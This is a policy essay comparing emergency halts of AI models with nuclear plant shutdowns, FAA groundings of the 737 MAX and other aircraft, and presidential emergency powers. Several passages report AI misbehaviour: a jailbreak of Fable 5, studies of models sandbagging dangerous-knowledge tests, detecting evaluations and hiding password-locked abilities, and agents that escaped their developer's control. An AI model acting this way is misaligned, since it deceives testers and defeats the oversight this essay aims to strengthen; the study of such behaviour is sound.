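An automatic shutdown rule didn't help either. As NIRS, a group critical of nuclear power, notes, the plant's license required operators to begin shutting down within six hours of establishing that the reactor was leaking. But FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the hole was about 0.025 gallons a minute. The license allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, forty times as much. A law that automatically switched off an AI model at some test score would have the same weakness if the test couldn't detect the dangerous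 ability.

### Where the time went

A halt can come late because officials don't recognize the danger, because they recognize it but don't act, or because their order takes time to work. The table separates these delays and includes the June order against Anthropic for comparison.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe calculations, 1978–79 | 134 days from the first call to the NRC | 5 days | 2 days |
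| Peach Bottom, 1987 | At least 5 months | 7 days, including the investigation | Up to 36 hours |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–02 | Probably several years for the hole | About 10 weeks, ending in a compromise | No order; shutdown 11 weeks after the compromise |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 2 days from release to the warning | About 1 day | Under 5 hours |

Detection accounts for most of the delay in the nuclear cases. In the earlier example of a model that could help someone attack a power grid, each day carried a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. Taking five days to decide would add nearly $500 million to the expected loss. If officials took 134 days to understand the warning, the chance of an attack in that time would be about 74%, and the expected loss about $7.4 billion. Understanding the warning a month sooner would therefore reduce the expected loss much more than making the decision a day faster.

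Independence from the president has little to do with detecting problems. The NRC was held back in 1978 by a company that didn't share its data, a misleading report and a memo that went astray between offices. At Davis-Besse, inspectors noticed boric acid deposits on the lid and in the plant's air monitors but didn't know what they could mean. The agency had rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected it less. Better training and a stronger right to demand data would have helped, and Congress could give both to a cabinet department as easily as to a commission.

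How quickly a shutdown order takes effect depends mostly on the system being shut down. A reactor takes a day or two to cool, while a developer can withdraw a model within hours.

Independence could make a real difference at the remaining step, the decision itself. In 1979 the NRC closed five plants without needing anyone's permission. When the head of a Maine company sent President Carter a telegram about it, the NRC replied. A cabinet secretary might have had to defend the order to the White House first, and the president might have preferred to wait.

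But the NRC also made the slowest decision in the table. If the inspector general was right, the agency gave way at Davis-Besse because of what a shutdown would cost the company, which was consistent with one of its official goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on the plants it regulates. Job protection doesn't shield officials from that kind of pressure. A cabinet secretary would have faced it too, perhaps along with calls from Ohio's politicians, so the case doesn't show that an elected executive would have been quicker.

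### How far reactors resemble models

An AI regulator might start from a much weaker position than the NRC. In 2004 the NRC had about 2,900 employees to oversee 104 reactors at 65 sites. Every reactor had a license, every working plant had resident inspectors, and the law required owners to give the agency complete and accurate information. CAISI sees frontier models before release only because developers have agreed to show them.

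The NRC's access to information is a bigger advantage than the small number of reactors, since even fewer companies build frontier models. In March 1979 the NRC knew within a day which other plants had the same flaw and whom to call. Without similar access, an AI commission would have to wait, as the White House did, for someone like Andy Jassy to phone. The commission's emergency powers would also need different wording from the NRC chairman's, which cover only facilities and materials that the NRC licenses or regulates.

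Detection should be easier with AI in one way. The NRC couldn't examine Davis-Besse's tubes while the reactor was running, so it ended up demanding proof it had no way to get. A regulator can inspect an AI model without shutting it down, by testing one copy while customers keep using another. It still has to know what to look for, which OpenAI's engineers found difficult with their own agents.

The biggest difference is how fast the danger can grow. The weak pipes were no weaker on March 13 than on March 8, and a damaging earthquake in any given week was unlikely, so the NRC had time to spend five days checking. Agents that are already breaking into other companies' computers could do most of their damage in an afternoon. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the pipe case about a model with a newly discovered dangerous ability that nobody has yet used, but very little about an attack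 in progress. Three Mile Island, where the NRC failed and afterwards had to change who was in charge, is a closer comparison for an attack.

### Timing the decision

The few nuclear cases are not enough to show whether an insulated regulator would be slower than a cabinet secretary, but timed drills could provide some of the missing evidence. Without notice, and sometimes at night, the organizers would give a commission's emergency chair and a secretary's office the same invented warning, the same test results and the same technical staff to question. They would record when each office understood the danger, when it decided and when a cooperating developer had restricted a test model.

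Some of the warnings in the drills would have to be false, because otherwise the best strategy would be to halt everything immediately, and the fastest office might be the most careless. The organizers should also run some drills in which one side has standing access to the developer and the other doesn't. If access saved weeks and the choice of office saved an hour, Congress should focus its debate on access.

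Drills would reveal less about political pressure, because halting an imaginary model doesn't put anyone's job at risk. To study that pressure, researchers need records of real cases, including those in which officials decided against a halt. The law could require whoever holds the emergency power to keep a log of when each warning arrived, who saw it and when they decided, and to publish it once that was safe. Such a log might have settled whether money influenced the Davis-Besse decision. It would also have shown when the government first called Anthropic on June 12, which the two sides still dispute.

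## Technical judgment: the record of aircraft groundings

A fast halt is only useful if the official who orders it has judged the danger correctly, and it isn't obvious that experts judge danger better than politicians. The best record for comparing the two is that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and can ground every plane of a given model. On the evening of March 12, 2019, two days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the FAA's acting head announced that he had no basis for grounding the model. Regulators in China and much of Europe had already grounded it. About 20 hours later, President Trump told reporters that the United States would ground it too.

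The FAA employs thousands of engineers, pilots and inspectors, but it is part of the Department of Transportation, and its administrator serves a five-year term without removal protection. In March 2019 it had only an acting administrator, Daniel Elwell. Its record is therefore better evidence about whether technical expertise helps than about whether insulation from political pressure does.

### How the FAA grounds a model

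The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires owners to inspect, repair or change an aircraft, or to stop flying it. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002).

The FAA normally publishes a draft directive and takes public comments before making it final. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that the agency can skip this step when the condition puts crews or passengers in imminent danger. Public comment helps improve rules that may last for decades, but it would make little sense to keep people on planes that might lose an engine while the FAA collected comments. The public can still comment afterwards, as the FAA invited people to do in a 2025 grounding.

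Federal law also lets the administrator issue an order that takes effect immediately if he or she finds an emergency related to safety in air commerce. Elwell used this power against the 737 MAX. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) let planes already in the air finish their flights but forbade them to take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The order would last until the FAA rescinded or changed it.

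Neither tool requires the FAA to know what caused an accident or to show a minimum probability of another one. The agency has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough, and this was the main disagreement over grounding the 737 MAX.

### Fifteen predicted crashes

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, and on December 3 its engineers completed a risk analysis, according to FlightGlobal, a trade publication.

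The engineers estimated that the flaw, if not fixed, would cause 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the directive in force. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA must issue at least a directive when the result is above 0.02. The estimate of 15.4 was 770 times that threshold. But the FAA, which had already issued a directive and expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019, let the planes keep flying.

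The decision looks less reckless given that the 15 crashes would have happened over decades, in a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 planes. If each plane flew for 30 years, the estimate implies one crash for about every 9,400 years of service by a single plane. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, and the fix was about seven months away. On these rough figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%, or an expected loss of about four lives. The engineers were well qualified to estimate that risk, but their training did not equip them to judge whether avoiding it was worth grounding several hundred planes.

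The estimate itself was probably far too low. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the engineers assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly if MCAS misfired. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once reached the same number in a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly varying answers and picked a reasonable figure from among them. He said the method takes a qualitative judgment and "makes it look quantitative". If one crew in four would have failed, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been 40% or more.

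Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS misfire and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no sign that the company ever told the FAA about it.

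The analysis doesn't seem to have had much effect on the agency's leaders either. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told the committee's staff that he didn't know the details. In February 2019, he described the Lion Air crash to two committee leaders as a "one-off". The FAA refused to tell the committee which of its senior officials had known about the prediction. People in an agency can understand a danger without the official who decides learning of it.

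### Three days in March 2019

On Sunday, March 10, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. By Tuesday, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the model. That evening Elwell defended waiting, saying the FAA's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no foreign regulator had given the agency data that would justify acting.

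The FAA had some reason to trust its approach. In the FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), Elwell told Congress that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997, which he credited to basing decisions on data. Two crashes of the same model may have unrelated causes, and a regulator that grounded planes whenever the public was frightened would often ground safe ones.

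But the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's own engineers had recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked similar, as Shepardson (2023) reported in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. On Tuesday one engineer drafted a new risk analysis, which an official took to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The December estimate had implied less than 1% over the same period. According to the inspector general, the engineer never completed the new analysis and managers never reviewed it, because they lacked detailed flight data. But the FAA had earlier said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, that it completed the analysis that day.

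On Wednesday, Canada grounded the plane after new satellite data showed possible similarities between the two flights, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The same day, Boeing's safety staff asked for an urgent call with Bahrami, showed him the paths of the two flights laid over each other, and told him that investigators had found a part of the wing-flap mechanism in the wreckage. Its position showed that the flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to work. Bahrami said he went straight to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA announced its order at 3 p.m.

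Trump had announced it about half an hour earlier. He had been inclined to ground the planes on Tuesday, until the FAA pushed back, according to a Washington Post report copied in *Trump disparages Boeing 737s in private before grounding the plane*. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had phoned him that day for support and thought he had it, according to AFP's *One year after Lion Air crash Boeing 737 MAX jets remains grounded* (2019). On Wednesday Muilenburg called again to recommend a temporary halt, Kitroeff, Gelles and colleagues (2019) reported in the New York Times.

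One reading is that politicians corrected the experts. Trump, dozens of foreign governments, and some of the FAA's own engineers favored a grounding a day before the agency did. In his order, Elwell cited only "some similarities" between the crashes that warranted investigating a possible shared cause. Some engineers had thought as much before the satellite data came in, which makes Elwell's Tuesday position harder to defend.

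The other reading is that the experts changed their position when new evidence arrived. Bahrami's account and the timing of Boeing's call support this, although Bahrami had his own reputation to protect. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* similarly interprets the inspector general's findings as showing that the FAA delayed to get and interpret better data, and did not override an internal recommendation.

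The second reading probably better explains why the order came on Wednesday, but the FAA still seems to have demanded too much evidence. It wanted evidence that the plane was unsafe before stopping it, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had demanded proof at Davis-Besse. The foreign regulators who acted first wanted some assurance that the plane was safe before letting it fly. They were mostly experts too, so the disagreement wasn't really between expertise and politics.

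Trump's decision turned out to be right, but he told reporters that it hadn't strictly been necessary and that he had made it partly for psychological reasons, according to the news report *President Trump orders grounding of all* (2019). A leader who responds to public fear will sometimes ground a dangerous plane early and sometimes ground a safe one after a crash caused by bad weather, and one correct decision doesn't show which is more common.

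The two-day delay probably added little risk. If the 25% estimate was right, the worldwide fleet had about a 0.5% chance of an accident each day. U.S. airlines had 74 of the 387 planes, so keeping those flying for two more days carried about a 1 in 500 chance of an accident. The December decision did far more harm. The officials who knew the most about the plane made that decision by their normal procedure, using a bad number, and no politician is known to have had any part in it.

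It was also unclear who made the final decision. Elwell signed the order, Trump announced it, and a White House adviser said Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had made the decision, according to The Week's *The White House is downplaying Trump's active role*. In 2023, the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA replaced it with an ordinary directive that required corrective work on each plane before it flew again (FAA, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020). Pilots also needed new training.

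### Four other groundings

| Model and year | First accident to grounding | Planes grounded | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | 12 days | 138 in the US | Inspectors had found cracks in other planes |
| 787, 2013 | 9 days | 6 in the US | Two batteries had failed, cause unknown |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 135 days (3 after the second crash) | 74 at US airlines | The two flights looked similar |
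| 737-9, 2024 | Less than a day | 171 | A panel had blown out, cause unknown |
| MD-11, 2025 | 4 days | 58 at FedEx, plus other operators' | An engine had torn off, cause unknown |

In May 1979 a DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The plane crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections and let planes that passed return to service. It grounded the whole model on June 6, after inspectors had found more damaged pylons, and lifted the order 37 days later. Investigators eventually traced the crash to a maintenance shortcut that had cracked the pylon.

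Before the 787 was grounded, a politician and an expert both misjudged its safety. After a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston in January 2013, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood and FAA administrator Michael Huerta said at a joint press conference that the plane was safe. Five days later a battery failed on another 787 during a flight in Japan, and the FAA grounded the model. Accident investigators later criticized inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions. The House committee considered these problems strikingly similar to the failures behind the 737 MAX.

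The agency has been quicker in its two most recent cases. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737-9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes within hours. Nineteen days after the accident, it approved an inspection that would let them return to service (FAA, 2024). A UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine and pylon during takeoff in Louisville on November 4, 2025, and the FAA grounded the model four days later. *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (FAA, 2025) stated that the cause was still under investigation.

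The MD-11 is a successor to the DC-10, and the 1979 crash may have helped the FAA see the danger quickly. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reports that the agency extended the order to those two models within a week because their pylons were similar. A halt order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover closely related AI models.

The FAA met little resistance when it grounded the MD-11 in 2025. UPS and FedEx had already parked their MD-11s when the order came (Duster, 2025, *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*). Boeing, which became responsible for the model when it bought the original manufacturer, had recommended the grounding (Broderick, 2025, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*). In April 2026, Louisville's congressman went further than the experts and urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026).

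None of these five orders was clearly a false alarm, and each came after an accident or a fire. The list shows that the FAA has become more willing to ground a model before it knows the cause. It can't show how often the agency judges correctly, because it omits the cases in which the FAA decided to let a plane keep flying. In one such case, smoke from a 737 MAX engine could enter the cockpit after a bird strike. According to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026), an inspector general's audit in April 2026 found that the FAA had largely followed its own policies, but that its review board had not fully resolved several concerns raised by accident investigators.

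### When the company holds the evidence

The FAA's judgment depended heavily on what Boeing told it. According to HSToday, a security news site, the inspector general found in 2021 that the agency had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA also lets Boeing employees do some of its certification work, and the inspector general doubted that they were independent enough. On March 13, 2019, Boeing supplied much of the evidence that led the FAA to ground the plane, so the company had considerable influence over when the agency acted.

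Boeing's influence continued during the grounding. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Pilot reactions were the weak point of the December 2018 analysis, and Boeing had withheld its own bad result on reaction times from the FAA.

Congress ordered an independent review of the FAA's risk method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that no agreement required manufacturers to supply the data the agency's analysts needed, so gathering it slowed their work. The FAA also had no guidance on measuring how uncertain a result was. Although it is a large agency with decades of experience, it had only one recognized expert in the method, so a single retirement could have removed much of its skill in this kind of analysis.

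An AI regulator would depend on developers even more. Accident investigators can recover a plane's wreckage, and satellites can track its flight without the manufacturer's help. A frontier model's weights, training records and most of its test results are on the developer's computers. The evidence that OpenAI's agents had escaped was in the company's logs, where nobody outside the company could have found it.

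The reviewers recommended that the FAA, manufacturers and airlines agree in advance on what data to collect and share. A similar agreement for AI would especially need to cover bad results. A developer that told the regulator about 50 reassuring tests but left out the one in which the model helped make a weapon would repeat what Boeing did with its simulator test. Congress could make hiding such a result an offense.

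### What a test can show about a model

The second part of the FAA's unsafe-condition test is easy to apply to AI. Planes of the same design can differ because of wear or poor maintenance, but copies of a model's weights are identical, so if one copy has a dangerous ability, they all do. The first part, showing that an unsafe condition exists, is much harder.

Aviation regulators have a long record to work from. Elwell told Congress that American airlines had flown more than 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death. A frontier model, by contrast, may be only days old when someone raises an alarm, and its developer may replace it within months. AI regulators therefore rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or will do when asked.

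Most evaluations cover only part of the danger. For a model to cause a disaster by helping an attacker, it must have the relevant ability, somebody must try to use it, and the attack must work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers see an 80% chance that a model can help with an attack on a power grid. If it can, there is a 5% chance that a capable attacker will use it within a month, and one such attack in four would succeed. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 1%. More testing might raise the 80% to nearly 100%, but that would raise the risk only to about 1.25%. If the 5% should have been 50%, the risk would be ten times as high. Like the FAA's figure for pilot errors, the estimate of whether someone will attempt an attack could matter most and have the least evidence behind it. Intelligence agencies may know more about this than the engineers who test models.

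A clean test result can also leave considerable risk. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get around a model's safeguards and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.3%. (This is the rule of three, which sets the limit at roughly three divided by the number of attempts.) But a popular model might face a million such attempts, and a success rate just under 0.3% would let through almost 3,000. Real attackers also look for weak spots and share what works, so their attempts may succeed more often than the testers'.

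Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 shows that testing before release can miss such weak spots. Even the replacement filter, which blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, might not stop a persistent attacker. If it missed 1% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Developers can reduce that chance by suspending accounts that keep trying.

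Models can also behave differently when somebody is testing them, whereas an aircraft part can't detect an inspection. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their normal scores on harmless questions. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. The best models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

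Deeper access may help with this. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless a password appeared in the request, and found that they could often recover the ability by training the models a little more on a few good examples. A regulator that could retrain a copy of a suspect model might uncover abilities that ordinary questions miss, but it would need access to the weights or the developer's cooperation. The researchers hid the abilities deliberately, so the method might work less well on a model that had learned to hide one by itself.

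An alarming evaluation result is a much better reason for a halt if the evaluation measures what the model adds to tools that attackers already have, as the dispute over Amazon's findings showed.

The MD-11 order suggests that officials can reasonably act before they understand the cause, provided they keep investigating. But the FAA also knows a lot about what makes a plane fit to return to service. After the 2024 accident, inspectors knew what a correctly attached panel looked like and could check each 737-9. In June, officials reportedly demanded proof that Fable's safeguards were impossible to bypass, but no test could have shown that, however expert the person judging the results.

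## Legitimacy: the record of presidential emergency economic powers

An official can judge a danger correctly and still use a power that nobody meant to give them. Supporters of giving emergency authority to the elected executive count on voters, Congress and the courts to prevent this. American presidents have tested that idea for almost fifty years under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets them restrict transactions with a foreign link after declaring an emergency. Courts have sometimes stopped a president from exceeding the law's limits, but it is much rarer for anyone to stop a president from declaring an emergency or keeping one in force.

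### A law meant to restrain presidents

Congress passed IEEPA to limit a presidential power that had grown without adequate control. Congress had let President Wilson regulate trade with wartime enemies in 1917, and it extended that power to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service study, recounts that congressional committees later discovered the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which sets the rules for declaring and ending emergencies, and IEEPA in 1977.

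To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president can then regulate, block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Congressional Research Service points out that no agency has to investigate or make findings first. The FRONTIER Act would require more documentation from the Secretary of Commerce to halt one model than IEEPA requires from a president to use these powers.

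An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress originally kept the right to end one by a majority vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, so Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors tighter limits on presidents, agreed with an interviewer on KTTZ (2025) that the Court had left the president's power in place while destroying the check on it.

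Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going. Under Ackerman's scheme, by contrast, 21 senators could eventually end one. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. The resolution passed the Senate 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor, but Trump vetoed it and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. According to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, Congress has effectively ended only one emergency, the coronavirus emergency in 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

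### Emergencies that last for decades

By September 1, 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, according to Casey and colleagues' updated study. In January 2024, the totals were 69 declared and 39 in force. Presidents had declared eight new emergencies in twenty months, while only one had ended. Emergencies under the act often last nearly a decade.

The oldest emergency began in November 1979, when Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage, and presidents of both parties have renewed it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists some odder cases. A second Iran emergency, from April 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. An emergency from August 2001 kept export controls in force because Congress had let the underlying law expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement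 for most of that law in 2018, but Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

These numbers are less troubling than they look, because most of the emergencies support sanctions, which are meant to last as long as a hostile government or terrorist group does. Presidents have also ended some emergencies, including those over South Africa in 1991 and Burma in 2016. Congress has repeatedly told presidents to use IEEPA for new sanctions, which suggests it does not think they took the power improperly. Still, a law for emergencies has become an ordinary instrument of foreign policy, and Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the yearly renewals a formality.

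Trump has extended the habit to domestic policy. According to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), he issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor did in four or eight years. The count is rough because it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". On his first day back in office, for example, Trump declared an energy emergency, citing a shortage of supply. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants from closing while the administration was blocking wind projects, which would have added to the supply.

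Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, calls rule by emergency a hallmark of authoritarian governments, whose leaders are tempted to exploit crises or invent them. She adds that an American president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution, so Congress could narrow them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would rewrite the rules for how emergencies end. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that Congress now has an opportunity to start constraining these powers. Diamond expects Trump to veto any attempt to do so.

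### What the courts have stopped

The most famous case predates IEEPA. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law authorized this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 55 days after the seizure. In a separate opinion that judges still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

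If the FRONTIER Act passed, a president who halted a model by some other route, despite the Act's exclusivity clause, would be acting against the will of Congress. Under Jackson's reasoning, that would put the president in the weakest legal position.

In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, and the Commerce Department then told app stores to stop offering them. But IEEPA doesn't let a president restrict "information or informational materials", such as films and photographs, even indirectly. On September 27, hours before the TikTok download ban was due to start, federal judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked it, relying on this exemption and a similar one for personal communications. The government had argued that it was regulating business deals rather than speech. In October a judge in Pennsylvania also relied on the exemption for information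 to block further restrictions on TikTok.

A week before the TikTok ruling, a judge in California blocked the WeChat ban for a different reason. The judge found that the ban raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app.

The largest case concerned tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. He raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The nine actions the act lets a president take on a transaction do not include taxing it.

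This ruling would help an AI developer less than it helped importers. The justices didn't ask whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies, and they gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. An order to stop foreigners from using a model is a prohibition. The developer could argue instead that Congress would not have granted power over a whole industry through general wording from 1977. Three of the six justices in the majority made a similar argument about tariffs, but the other three thought it unnecessary and the dissenters rejected it.

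Courts tend to ask whether a president's action fits the law, and to let politicians decide whether there is an emergency. Diamond notes that nearly 100 emergency powers require only a declaration, which gives a judge little to review. There have been exceptions, though. A judge appointed by Trump blocked the deployment of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that the president's determination was "simply untethered to facts".

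### Could these powers stop a training run?

Suppose an American company is training a model in Texas with American staff and money. The model isn't finished, so it has no foreign customers. The president learns that the model may soon be able to escape the company's control and wants to stop the run tonight.

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reviewed the laws a president might use. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that existing laws could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI, although several could support part of one. The paper didn't examine an emergency halt specifically, but its analysis suggests that a president would have trouble using each of the three most relevant powers.

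| Power | What the president must first do | Could it stop the run in Texas? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Find that an order would promote the national defense | Perhaps indirectly, by diverting chips or staff |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Proclaim a war or national emergency | Perhaps on a literal reading, but courts might reject it |

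IEEPA would not let a president shut down a purely domestic company's computer in Texas, because the danger would not come from abroad and no foreigner would have an interest in the property. Real companies, however, usually have foreign investors and employees, and they buy chips made in Taiwan. If there were a foreign threat, a president could probably use IEEPA to stop the next shipment of chips, but this would not affect chips already installed.

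IEEPA gives the president more authority once a model is on sale. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. They say it is unclear whether the exemption for information covers a model's weights. A chatbot's replies to a customer in France look more like the films and photographs that Congress wanted to protect than weights do, so the TikTok rulings could be a serious obstacle.

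A president might not need a new declaration. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hackers. Eight years later, President Biden relied on that declaration to order rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers training powerful AI models. The connection was reasonable, since such a model might help hackers, but few people in 2015 can have expected the declaration to be used to regulate AI.

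The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, does not require a foreign link. Title I lets the president make companies fill government contracts before others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. In principle, the government could give scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. Suppose the Texas run needs 80,000 chips for three months and the company owns 100,000. If government orders took up half of them, the run would need almost five months on the rest. The orders would only delay the model unless they took up nearly all the chips.

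Bullock and colleagues thought such an aggressive use of Title I was unlikely. No administration had used the power to allocate since the end of the Cold War, and even during the coronavirus pandemic the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from making something. Critics have argued that a law about production can't be used for restriction, but Bullock and colleagues found this unpersuasive. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and the version Bullock and colleagues studied was due to expire in September 2025.

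Other parts of the act look more useful before an emergency than during one. Biden used its information-gathering section to make developers report their training runs and safety tests. Another section protects companies from antitrust suits over agreements the president has approved, which could let competing developers agree to pause together.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act comes closest to letting a president shut down a data center. In a national emergency, it lets the president close "any device" that emits certain radio frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added this wording in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers would follow radio signals to American cities. Computers emit such frequencies too, so the section, read literally, could cover a data center. But a judge might not accept that a data center is a navigational aid, and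 Bullock and colleagues call any such use completely unprecedented. The next subsection would let a president close wire communications, which might cut the data center off from the internet, but only during a war or the threat of one.

The later studies by Ball and Frazier and by Colgan and colleagues didn't find a better option. A president facing the Texas run would therefore have to choose between asking the company to stop and stretching a law written for something else. The company might well comply either way, as Anthropic did with the export-control letter in June.

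### How well elections and courts correct mistakes

Defenders of presidential power can point out that courts and elections corrected several of these actions. Truman gave back the steel mills. Courts stopped the TikTok and WeChat bans before they took effect. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's plan to cancel some $430 billion in student debt under another emergency law before the government carried it out. Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office and revoked the orders against TikTok and WeChat that June.

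The tariff case is less reassuring. The Court ruled more than a year after Trump announced the first of the tariffs, and by then the government had collected over $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump imposed new tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling. The ruling still made a difference, because the second law caps such tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days.

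A delay like that could badly hurt an AI developer. A mistaken halt that cost $20 million a day would cost about $1.1 billion if a court acted as quickly as it did over the steel mills, and about $7.7 billion if the case took as long as the one over the tariffs. In the longer case, the model would be obsolete before the company won. Congress could shorten the delay by giving courts a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act does for scheduling a challenge to a final order.

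Elections are slower still, and voters weigh many other issues. Probably few of them chose Biden in 2020 because of WeChat. A new president also inherits the old powers and usually keeps them, which is how the emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979.

Faster courts also wouldn't help when a president fails to act. All of these cases were about presidents who did too much. A court can end a false alarm, but nobody could sue under IEEPA to make a president declare an emergency, so a missed danger would go uncorrected until the next election or the disaster. The workers' right to sue under the workplace-safety law offers more protection against inaction.

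### An election or a narrow law

Given Goitein's point about where emergency powers come from, a president using IEEPA and a commissioner using an AI law would both be relying on power that Congress had delegated to them. The choice is therefore more complicated than one between an elected president and an unelected regulator. The president could also claim a mandate from the voters, while the commissioner could argue that Congress had debated this very power, defined the danger and set a time limit.

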